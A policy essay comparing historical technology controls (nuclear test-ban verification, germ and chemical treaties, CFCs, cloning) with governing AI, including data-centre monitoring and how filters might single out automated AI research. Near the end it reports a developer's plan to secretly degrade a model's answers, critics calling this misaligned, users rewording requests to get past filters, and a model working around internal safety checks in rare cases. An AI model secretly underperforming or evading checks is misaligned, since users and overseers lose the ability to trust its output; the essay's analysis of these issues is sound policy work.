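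A cheat might also muffle the explosion. In 1959 Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. A government panel thought a factor of ten more likely. Either would make monitoring seriously harder, but the cavity would be difficult to dig. American engineers planned one for a 100-ton explosion, which they expected to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun the cavity itself.

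The West and the Soviet Union could not agree how often inspectors should visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Western request fell from about twenty visits a year to seven, according to a message to Khrushchev in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. The Soviet Union first offered three. It withdrew that offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, but it later returned to two or three. Kennedy (1963) told Khrushchev that inspections were essential "not just because of the concern of our Congress", but his own officials disagreed about how many they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

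Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, proposed a way to get more inspections without exposing more secrets. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, he noted that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military sites. He suggested that the Soviet Union could keep its limit of three inspections for the whole country and allow two more in the Kuriles alone. Wiesner thought this would deter cheating about as well as five inspections anywhere, but he was not sure that Khrushchev wanted a test ban at all.

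The idea did not produce a deal. In July 1963 the three governments instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect violations from outside, but did not ban underground tests. Nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

### Who decides how much doubt is acceptable

Neither three nor seven came from a seismologist's calculation. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on checking limits on AI, explains this using Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Gallagher argues that calling verification "adequate" is a political choice about how much doubt to tolerate. Scientists can estimate how small a test their instruments would detect and how often the instruments would raise a false alarm, but they cannot say what risk a government should accept. Opponents of the test ban assumed that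 cavities would be easy to build and that any chance of cheating was unacceptable. Supporters emphasised how hard the cavities would be to dig and the consequences for a government caught cheating.

Coe and Vaynman think such accounts overstate the role of domestic politics. They argue that hawks are a problem only because the trade-off makes each side refuse the access that would satisfy the other side's hawks. This fits the Soviet complaints about spying, but it fits events in Washington less well. By early 1963 a comprehensive treaty probably lacked the votes to pass the Senate, even if Khrushchev had accepted the number of inspections the Americans wanted. By the late 1960s seismologists could meet the American standard of 1963, yet governments did not agree on a comprehensive treaty until 1996. In a later book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role and argues that uncertainty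 after a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible.

### The biological treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans governments from developing or possessing germ weapons, but it created no inspectorate, partly because the technology is hard to inspect. A fermenter, a tank in which microbes grow, can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon. Nuclear inspectors can compare a stock of uranium with a threshold, but a threshold is less useful for bacteria, because a tiny sample can multiply into a dangerous quantity within days.

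Politics mattered at least as much. The negotiators left out verification because the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspections. The United States did not insist on them because it saw little military use for biological weapons, had already decided to give up its own, and assumed that the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat. The Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing, and hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and without a right to inspect the laboratory, other governments could not prove otherwise.

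Negotiators tried to add inspections to the treaty in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001–02. Biotechnology companies, which had more than 125 genetically engineered drugs approved by 2000, wanted to protect their trade secrets. Governments did not want to open laboratories that worked on defences against germ warfare, since an enemy could learn which diseases a country was unprepared for. Some developing countries wanted the treaty to end the Australia Group's export controls on treaty members, which Western governments refused. The United States rejected the draft, partly because it did not believe the inspections would catch cheats.

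The Chemical Weapons Convention did get inspectors, although Vaynman and Volpe give chemicals and biotechnology the same scores. In both, military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and there is little military integration and a great deal of civilian integration. They attribute the different outcomes to the secrets that inspections could expose. Chemical companies were already heavily regulated and used mature processes that competitors largely understood, whereas biotechnology companies were making new discoveries. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the evidence for the theory, because Vaynman and Volpe put chemicals in the low-integration column and modern biotechnology in the dead zone only after studying which concerns had prevailed in each set of negotiations. Someone who knew only the scores could not have predicted which treaty would get inspectors.

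### Where data centres fit

Vaynman and Volpe left computer chips and high-performance computers out of their dataset because neither is a weapon in itself. In a quick separate scoring, they rated both as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put them in the dead zone. They expect military AI to fall there too. An inspector would need to examine an AI system's inner workings to know what it was for, and doing so could reveal secrets about many other products and weapons. They suggest regulating what governments do with such technology rather than what they own, although governments could then respond only after the damage was done.

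Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, is more hopeful. He places data centres between biotechnology and missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise. A site that trains frontier models contains thousands of chips and needs a lot of power and cooling, so it is easy to detect. But the same chips could be running a commercial product, analysing intelligence or training a model in breach of an agreement, and these uses look much alike from outside.

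As a test case, Daley imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain amount of computation before it starts, but does not limit the size of runs. Even this agreement assumes that each government values being warned more than being able to surprise the other, and a country that expected to gain a permanent lead would have little reason to sign. To check a declaration, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also help them infer how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, which sites do national-security work and how a leading company organises its research.

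Daley argues that better monitoring tools can leave less room for agreement. Software that can find an undeclared training run in usage records may also reveal how often a company runs experiments or how reliable its computers are. It can combine the records with satellite pictures, job advertisements and figures for power use. A future AI system may extract still more from records that seem harmless today. A government that fears this will hand over less information, which leaves the other side less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then use the uncertainty to demand more access, and those demands increase the fear of spying.

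Daley bases this on reasoning, not observed cases, and the opposite can also happen. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, a better tool lowers the access needed to catch cheating, but it may also lower the access that the inspected state can safely allow. The room for agreement shrinks only if the safe level falls faster than the needed level. The sensor at the missile factory made agreement easier because it checked only one thing. Tools that need large amounts of general data are more likely to make agreement harder.

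His remedy, which he calls filterability, would make data-centre monitoring more like that sensor. The system would separate the answer to the agreed question from everything else it could reveal. The inspected government could check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on their promise to ignore the rest. Some proposals for chips that report on their own use have the same aim. Daley admits that nobody knows whether filterability would work against a determined state. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody can stop an intelligence agency from combining the permitted answers with what it knows from elsewhere.

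Computing is also harder to check than missiles. A missile stays the same type after it leaves the factory, but an operator can switch a chip to a different task within seconds or split one training run among several companies. Monitors would have to watch continuously and act before the developer had finished and copied the model.

Daley wants chip makers, AI companies, government agencies and independent scientists to start testing monitoring systems now, including what information they leak, before governments commit to negotiating positions. He cites the scientists who spent two decades developing methods that later went into the 1996 test-ban treaty, though he thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing. The earlier test-ban talks support testing monitoring methods first. Later measurements showed that there were no such events as the hundreds of ambiguous earthquakes a year that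 American senators and negotiators were arguing over in 1959.

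## How strong is the evidence that these features explain success?

Once we know how a control turned out, we can easily find reasons for the result. The satellite makers' lost sales and Syria's hidden bombs both seem to follow from the technology involved, but a historian could probably have explained the opposite results too. A fairer test is to score every case on the same five features and check whether the scores correlate with the outcomes.

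| Case | Physical chokepoint | Few suppliers | Detectable signature | Modest civilian value | Slow diffusion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Present | Partial | Partial | Present | Partial | Nine nuclear-armed states, and some secret programmes that came to light late |
| Weapons chemicals since 1997 | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent | Declared stockpiles destroyed, but Syria kept hidden weapons |
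| CoCom's strategic goods | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial | Probably some delay to Soviet military technology |
| American satellites, 1999–2014 | Absent | Partial | Present | Absent | Absent | Lost sales and little visible benefit |
| Methamphetamine ingredients, 1995 | Partial | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Large disruption, mostly over within 18 months |
| Germ weapons since 1972 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |

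Some of these marks are debatable. Fissile material gets only "partial" for its signature because reactors are easy to spot but centrifuge plants are not. Slow diffusion is the most awkward column because successful controls slow diffusion, so counting slow diffusion as a cause of success counts the outcome twice. Fissile material's mark in that column refers to the ability to make it, which has spread much further than the bomb.

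The top and bottom rows of the table fit the list of features well, but the second row, weapons chemicals, does not. It has only one partial mark, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has achieved more than the satellite rules did.

### What six cases can show

If we sort the six outcomes into successes and failures, a column filled in by coin toss has a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six. But historians can choose from many possible features, and if they tried 20 irrelevant ones, the chance that at least one would match perfectly is 1 − (63/64)²⁰, or about 27%. The table also can't show how much each feature contributes, or whether two of them matter only in combination, because five features with three possible marks each can combine in 243 ways, and six cases cover at most six of them.

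A few cases can still refute a general claim. For example, one clear success without a chokepoint would refute the claim that control is impossible without one. The details within a case are also evidence. We can see how the control on precursors to Iraq failed without comparing it with any other, because we know that middlemen got them there by giving false destinations.

### Did most countries want the bomb?

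President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Controls may explain why only nine countries have them today, but a lack of interest may also explain it. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads a philanthropic programme on nuclear weapons, argues in Asterisk that the vast majority of countries weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against the bomb.

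The best evidence that supply controls get too much credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons comes from countries that had centrifuge technology but never built a bomb. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. In a *3 Questions* interview with MIT News, he said the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, and many of them, such as Italy and Sweden, never built weapons. If Kemp is right, governments should pay more attention to the threats and the desire for status that make leaders want a bomb.

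But how much a government wants a bomb depends partly on the controls. It might want one that took two years and attracted no attention, but lose interest if it took ten years under sanctions. Robichaud similarly argues that inspections and the threat of sanctions added to the drawbacks of seeking a bomb, while alliances reduced the benefits. Kemp also acknowledges that Libya, and possibly Iraq, struggled because their institutions were bad at running research programmes, and that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse. Supply controls may therefore have mattered most for governments that were hesitant or badly organised.

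It is hard to measure statistically whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty reduces proliferation. Countries choose whether to join, and those that never wanted a bomb have little reason to refuse, as Danny Bressler explains in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. Of 13 statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

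Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how likely each country was to join, then comparing members with similar non-members. They found that the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it, nearly a sixfold difference. Hidden motives could still explain some of the gap, though CSIS notes that their effect would have to be very large to reverse the result. The study also measures the effect of treaty membership as a whole, so it doesn't show whether export controls, inspections or the promise itself made the difference.

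Bressler's companion CSIS article, *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, adds that inspections gave other governments information they could act on, notably about North Korea and Iran. This is a good reply to the claim that the treaty merely attracted countries that had no interest in the bomb. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) make the general point in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both attract countries already willing to comply and restrain its members. Most of the credit may belong elsewhere, as the demand argument holds, but that doesn't show that the controls achieved nothing.

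### The regimes that survived

People study the famous control regimes because they lasted. If many failed and forgotten attempts had the same features, those features explain much less of the success than they seem to.

In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it. According to one explanation reported in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the 1968 treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Uranium was no easier to enrich in 1946 than in 1968, so the physical features can't explain why the first plan failed and the second succeeded.

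Not all the evidence comes from famous successes. The table includes the satellite rules because they went badly. Giommoni and colleagues' review of controls on drug ingredients found more failures than successes, and Vaynman and Volpe's study of arms control included weapons that states never agreed to control.

Selection can also hide successes. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that since the late 1970s American sanctions have failed to stop nuclear programmes already under way but have deterred other countries from starting one. Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb. The threat of sanctions deters eight that depend on American trade or protection, and two isolated governments go ahead anyway. Counting only the sanctions the United States imposed would show two failures and miss the eight successes. Miller's evidence includes statistics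 for 1950–2000 and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

The known cases may make controls look more or less effective than they are. The failure of the Baruch Plan is still a serious problem for any purely physical explanation of success, because a chokepoint is of little use to governments that cannot agree on who should control it.

### Features that work only together

Adding up the marks in each row would be misleading, because it assumes that every feature helps by the same amount regardless of the others. The value of detection clearly depends on whether someone acts on it. Inspectors caught North Korea cheating, for example, but nobody stopped it. The chance of stopping a cheat is roughly the chance of noticing the cheating multiplied by the chance that someone then acts. If these are 90% and 10%, the control stops 9% of cheats. Perfect detection would raise this only to 10%, whereas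 a 50% chance of action would raise it to 45%.

The supply of nuclear technology and the demand for weapons also affect each other. For example, reaching a technical threshold can change the politics of whether to build a bomb. Sagan (2010) complains that scholars have long studied supply and demand separately and neglected this relationship. A later review, *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, says that researchers still lack robust knowledge of how civilian nuclear power affects the spread of weapons.

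This is a good reason not to use the list as a score. It is still useful as a set of questions about who could refuse to supply the technology, whether the buyer could manage without those suppliers, and whether anyone would notice and respond. A control can fail because of one weak answer, even if the other answers are good.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) looked like poor candidates for control. They cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays, cleaned electronics and went into insulating foam. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) quotes a 1975 DuPont estimate that industries tied to CFCs added more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. DuPont was the largest producer and was then fighting regulation.

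Scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States first restricted aerosols on its own, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market as a result, while European companies went on selling. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production by 2000, and later tightened the limits. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), the agreement has halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

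Two features on the list helped control CFCs. Production was concentrated, with DuPont alone holding more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, and scientists could measure traces of CFCs in the air. The International Science Council also credits the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with countries outside the agreement, and a fund that paid developing countries' costs.

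DuPont's change of position also mattered. By the late 1970s its chemists had identified substitutes for CFCs, but customers would not pay more for them while CFCs remained available. CFCs were not very profitable, and after the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, DuPont officials expected strict American rules. An international limit would bind the company's competitors and create a market for the substitutes, which would sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. Users could afford this because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. If CFCs made up 1% of the refrigerator's price, a tenfold increase in their price would add only 9%.

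The ozone layer is a slower and less direct measure of success. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranked the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). Atmospheric conditions affect the hole's size from year to year, so the production figures are better evidence that the control worked. The control still has a gap, though. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that emissions from chemicals used to make other products could help delay recovery by up to a decade.

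The Montreal Protocol shows that a technology can be controlled even when it has high civilian value. Control depends on how much legitimate users lose by switching to the best substitute, so substitutes belong on the list of features that explain success. It also matters who can use the substitutes. A substitute for CFCs helped the control because it kept food cold just as well, while substitutes for ephedrine defeated a control because traffickers could use them to keep making methamphetamine. In the nuclear case, reactor fuel does not satisfy a government that wants a bomb.

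### Human cloning

Researchers clone an animal by replacing the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell and implanting the embryo in a womb. Scottish scientists used this method to produce Dolly the sheep in 1996, after 277 attempts, and Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned this way in 2018. Fertility clinics in many countries have much of the equipment and skill to try it with people, but nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, claimed to have produced one in 2002 but never let independent scientists test the child's DNA.

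Many countries ban human reproductive cloning, but the United States has no federal ban, and the 2005 United Nations declaration against it is not binding. Most scientists consider cloning people wrong, partly because so many cloned animals die before or soon after birth. There is also little demand, because infertile couples have other options and no company or army would gain much by being first. We can't tell how strong the norm against cloning people is when so few have a reason to break it.

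A related norm, against creating babies from gene-edited embryos, did fail. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, but punishing him could not undo the experiment.

Cloning shows that a technology can stay unused without a physical chokepoint. It does have another feature on the list, modest civilian value, and it suggests a new one, weak demand for the forbidden use. Norms are harder to add because people often infer a norm from the same restraint it is supposed to explain. Better evidence that norms matter would be a government or company giving up something it clearly wanted.

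### What the nuclear comparison can do for AI

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history or theory to draw lessons for AI governance. The search covered academic databases and the web, including policy papers and preprints in English, and then the references in the works it found. Hatz sorted them into four problem areas:

- The early development of a powerful technology. Some of these works study the physicists who tried to keep fission research secret before 1945, with limited success, and the Soviet spies who got into the American bomb project.
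- International security and strategy. Proposals include deterring rivals by threatening their AI infrastructure, and sharing the benefits of AI with countries that accept limits on advanced chips.
- International institutions and agreements. Many works discuss an AI version of the IAEA, but most of them also stress how hard it is to monitor software.
- Safety rules within a country. These works borrow from the regulation of nuclear power and other risky industries, for example by making developers prove that a system's risks are below a set limit.

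Several of the reviewed works warn against relying too much on nuclear history, because it happened only once, the records may be biased, and nobody can rerun events without a particular policy. Hatz still argues that the comparison is useful for describing strategic problems, identifying policies that would fail and making ambitious proposals thinkable, none of which requires AI to be very similar to nuclear weapons. That defence is reasonable, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that nuclear-style controls would work. Hatz also excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case, which may have removed some of the analogy's critics.

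Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers, think the comparison does more harm than good. They argue that an export cartel works only if its members control something that others can't get without them, and that AI has no such input. A few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips, but Horowitz and Kahn expect others to catch up. They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a technology that is already widespread.

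Others borrow only particular mechanisms. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues take the idea of controlling a physical input and apply it to chips, while warning that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that a released model has no direct nuclear parallel. Belfield (2024) goes further in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposing an inspection agency and an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries with approved safety rules. He notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

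Belfield's figures are strong evidence that AI has few suppliers, but CoCom and the satellite rules show that having few suppliers guarantees little if the buyer can wait or go elsewhere. He accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms greatly reduced the need for very large training runs. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how long a small group of chip makers will remain indispensable. But Horowitz and Kahn's condition is too strict as a general rule, because the Chemical Weapons Convention has restrained trade without a chokepoint.

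## Can automated AI research be separated from ordinary use of AI?

Regulators must define what a rule covers before they can enforce it. Chemical inspectors can test for thiodiglycol, which is the same molecule in a printing works and a weapons plant. No comparable test identifies automated AI research, which consists mostly of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Customers in every industry use the same AI models for the same kinds of work.

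Sometimes AI research and ordinary work even use the same product. OpenAI sells its coding agent, Codex, to software developers. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, it reported that its own researchers had used Codex to monitor and debug the model's training run. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes the passage.

### Three ordinary jobs

Suppose a supermarket chain asks an AI agent why some sales appear twice in its records. The agent has to debug a data pipeline, the series of programs that collects, cleans and stores the data. A laboratory preparing text for a new language model has a similar problem, because the same web pages appear many times, and the agent would run much the same checks there. The job is AI research only if the cleaned data will go into a new model, and the agent's files may not show whether it will.

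Another customer wants a faster kernel, a small program that tells a chip how to carry out one operation, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. AI training relies heavily on this kind of multiplication, but so do many scientific simulations. A faster kernel could save money for a company that runs a chatbot and let a laboratory do more experiments on the same chips. If one company does both, the same code is both ordinary engineering and AI research.

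Suppose a hospital wants a small open-weight model to summarise its discharge letters. An AI agent trains several versions with different settings, tests each on letters not used in training, and keeps the best. This is technically AI development, and its small scale doesn't distinguish it from frontier research, because frontier laboratories also test ideas on small models first. It would become a worrying kind of research if the aim were a training method that would improve much larger models. The hospital only wants good summaries, though it could discover such a method by accident.

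### Where a rule could draw the line

A regulator could define the restricted activity by the task, the user, the scale of resources or the intent.

| Line drawn by | What the rule would restrict | Honest work it would catch | Research it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Named jobs, such as building software for very large training runs | University and safety research | Jobs split into ordinary-looking pieces |
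| User | AI use by listed companies | Those companies' product development and office work | Companies not yet on the list, or hidden behind another customer |
| Scale | Use above a set amount of computing power or spending | Large commercial users, such as banks | Small experiments, or use spread over many accounts |
| Intent | Work meant to produce more capable general AI | Very little | Anyone who lies about the purpose |

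Separating automated AI research from ordinary use by intent would fit the danger best, and the Chemical Weapons Convention uses intent this way for poison gas. But under the convention, quantity can be evidence of intent, whereas a software company may have good commercial reasons for almost any amount of AI use. The scale of AI use can at least be measured, although people dispute how much computing power automated research needs.

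A line drawn by task is the easiest to apply to a single request, but it works better for describing work inside a company. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that developers report how far AI has taken over each category of research task, on a scale from AL0 to AL5, and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. Anthropic already publishes such levels, though only as totals. OpenAI uses the same list of tasks but reports how often its agents succeed. A California state agency has recommended requiring similar reports.

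Proposed definitions of automated AI research vary widely in breadth. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) counts any use of AI to speed up AI research and development as "automated", and reserves "fully automated" for a process that AI systems run from start to finish. A rule based on the broad definition would cover a programmer at an AI company who lets a model complete a line of code, while a rule based on the narrow one would not yet cover anyone.

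The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would require developers to report any internal model that had shown, "when unprompted", that it could automate or substantially speed up advanced AI research. Because this test applies to the model instead of its use, officials would not have to judge individual requests. But the word "unprompted" could leave a large gap. GPT-5.6 Sol needed a brief prompt before it post-trained the smaller Luna model, so a literal reading might exclude that episode.

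### The limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has tried to separate uses of AI by task. On 9 June 2026 it released one new model in two forms, Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners and Fable 5 for everyone else. Fable 5 had extra classifiers, separate AI systems that detect restricted topics. If a request concerned cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice.

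The model's system card, a report on its safety and abilities, described another set of limits, on "frontier LLM development" (an LLM is a large language model). Its examples were designing AI chips, writing software that spreads a training run over many chips, and building pipelines for pretraining, in which a model learns from its main body of text. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well, and the user would not be told. Anthropic planned to do this by altering the user's prompt, adding "steering vectors" that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or retraining a small part of the model. In the original wording, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

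Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company feared speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". The company was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit would also slow down those who ignored the terms.

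The criticism began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called the policy "secret sabotage". He thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to protect their market position. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help.

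Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, was mainly angry about the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, even if they were frustrating, and asked why it hadn't built a visible filter for AI research. But he called a model that secretly becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned AI". He could no longer trust it for his own work because he couldn't tell whether a poor answer was a mistake or deliberate.

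By 10 June Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible, and the next day it amended the system card. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust enough takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could have a narrower target, which let it release the model quickly and expect very few false positives, but it now considered this the "wrong tradeoff". Its spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

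Restricting AI use by task is difficult because a user who sees each block can reword the request until it gets through. The filter therefore has to block more related requests, including more legitimate work. Hiding the filter reduces this problem, but then honest users can't report mistakes.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its own best model for frontier research while hindering others, so the frontier would keep advancing and the gap would grow. Making the limits visible did not answer this objection. The limits restricted who could use Fable 5 for automated AI research, but they exempted Anthropic, which had the strongest model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends the limits on the ground that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help rivals, whether its motive is safety, competition or both. The amended system card still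 has a heading that calls the first version of the limits "competitive use safeguards".

Anthropic has kept the restriction in later models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 all pass a "narrow set" of frontier development tasks to Opus 5. The examples are now software for spreading training over many chips, AI chip design, and kernels for certain non-standard chips. Pretraining pipelines are no longer listed, but these are only examples, so the coverage may not have changed. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text that the user didn't write could trigger a block.

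Programs that use the model directly receive a refusal labelled "frontier_llm", unless the programmer has arranged for another model to take over. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* defines this category as requests that could help develop competing AI models, and says that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger it. This is an odd definition of dangerous research because it depends on who competes with Anthropic. A company that automated its research but had no plan to sell a rival model might fall outside it.

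### How many flags would be wrong

Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Let *p* be the share of requests that really are for frontier AI development, *d* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of other requests that it flags by mistake. The share of all flags that are false is then

*f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *d* · *p*)

Suppose *p* is 0.03%, the figure in Anthropic's estimate, and the filter catches 90% of the real cases. Out of a million requests, 300 are real cases and the filter flags 270 of them. The number of mistakes depends on *f*:

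| Other requests flagged by mistake | Correct flags per million requests | False flags per million requests | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 270 | 9,997 | 97% |
| 0.1% | 270 | 1,000 | 79% |
| 0.01% | 270 | 100 | 27% |
| 0.001% | 270 | 10 | 4% |

If a filter wrongly flagged only one harmless request in a thousand, about four in five of its flags would therefore be false. For most of its flags to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than about one harmless request in 3,700. The share of false flags rises if the filter misses real cases, and would be 87% in the second row if it caught only half of them.

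False flags also add up over a long job. An agent that makes 500 harmless requests has a 39% chance of at least one false flag if the error rate is 0.1% per request, and a 5% chance if it is 0.01%, assuming the errors are independent. In reality they would cluster, so an accountant might never see one while a university machine-learning group might see them every day. In Anthropic's apps, one flag moves the rest of the conversation to Opus unless the user switches back.

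This calculation assumes that 0.03% of requests are real cases, whereas Anthropic's figure was an estimate of how much traffic its hidden limits would affect. If that estimate was right and included mistakes, the hidden filter flagged at most 300 requests per million, so it wrongly flagged at most about 0.03% of ordinary requests. But nearly all the flags could still have been false. If only 30 requests per million were real cases and the filter caught 27 of them, the other 273 flags, or 91%, would have been mistakes.

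Anthropic has not published an error rate for the visible version. In September 2026 it listed frontier AI development among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, and it charges users for blocked requests in those categories to discourage people from probing the filter. Its developer documentation refers to "low volumes of false positives", but these could still be a high proportion of all flags because real cases are so rare.

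Also restricting the filter by user would greatly reduce the share of its flags that are false. Suppose all the real cases came from a few organisations that produced 1% of the traffic. If the filter were applied only to them, 3% of the requests it checked would be real cases. With the same 90% detection and 0.1% error rate, only about 3.5% of its flags would be false, compared with 79% when it was applied to everybody. Anthropic's estimate that the affected traffic was concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations suggests that this kind of targeting is possible. But a company could avoid the filter by buying access through another business, as Iraq's purchasing agents did when they posed as a pesticide enterprise.

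The acceptable number of errors depends on what happens after a flag. Getting an answer from Opus after a flag is a small inconvenience for most people. A government that used the same flags to suspend accounts or prosecute users would need far better evidence.

### What customers are paying for

Anthropic had to keep the restriction narrow because the skills that speed up AI research are the ones it sells. In its launch announcement, Anthropic advertised Fable 5 for software engineering, knowledge work and scientific research, and said that the model's lead over earlier models grew with the length and complexity of the task. Automated AI research needs an agent that can write software, judge which experiments are worth trying and keep working for a long time. A bank replacing its old computer systems needs most of these abilities, and a drug company needs all of them. According to Interconnects,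 Fable 5 cost twice as much to use at launch as Anthropic's Opus models, so customers were paying extra for improvements in these abilities.

Anthropic's biology safeguards show how a broad restriction can block legitimate work. Fable 5 passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so it "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development", according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*. The company can accept this because most of its customers are not biologists. An equally broad restriction on programming or experimental design would remove the main reason to buy the model.

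AI differs most from fissile material in how hard it is to separate dangerous use from ordinary use. Hardly any civilians need uranium enriched to 90%, and power stations run on a weaker grade that cannot explode. Customers blocked from Fable likewise still get an answer from Opus, a capable but weaker model, but Opus can still do AI research. The restriction would slow a competitor substantially only if Opus were much worse than Fable, and in that case it would also hurt every university or hospital that the filter flags by mistake.

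### Research inside the laboratories

Automated AI research is much easier to separate from ordinary use inside the few companies that do frontier research. Their researchers belong to known teams, and the company knows whether an agent is working on the next model because it assigned the work, so it doesn't have to guess from a single request. AI research is also common there, so fewer of a filter's flags would be wrong. If 80% of a research team's requests were for AI research, a filter that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would be wrong in fewer than one flag in 300.

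The companies also keep detailed records. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI has published figures on how quickly its staff run experiments, how much researchers use coding agents for each kind of task, and how often people have to intervene. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use found the model working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses examined. A company that can find such rare events in its logs could probably also count how many responses served AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking how research spending is divided between people and machines, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions.

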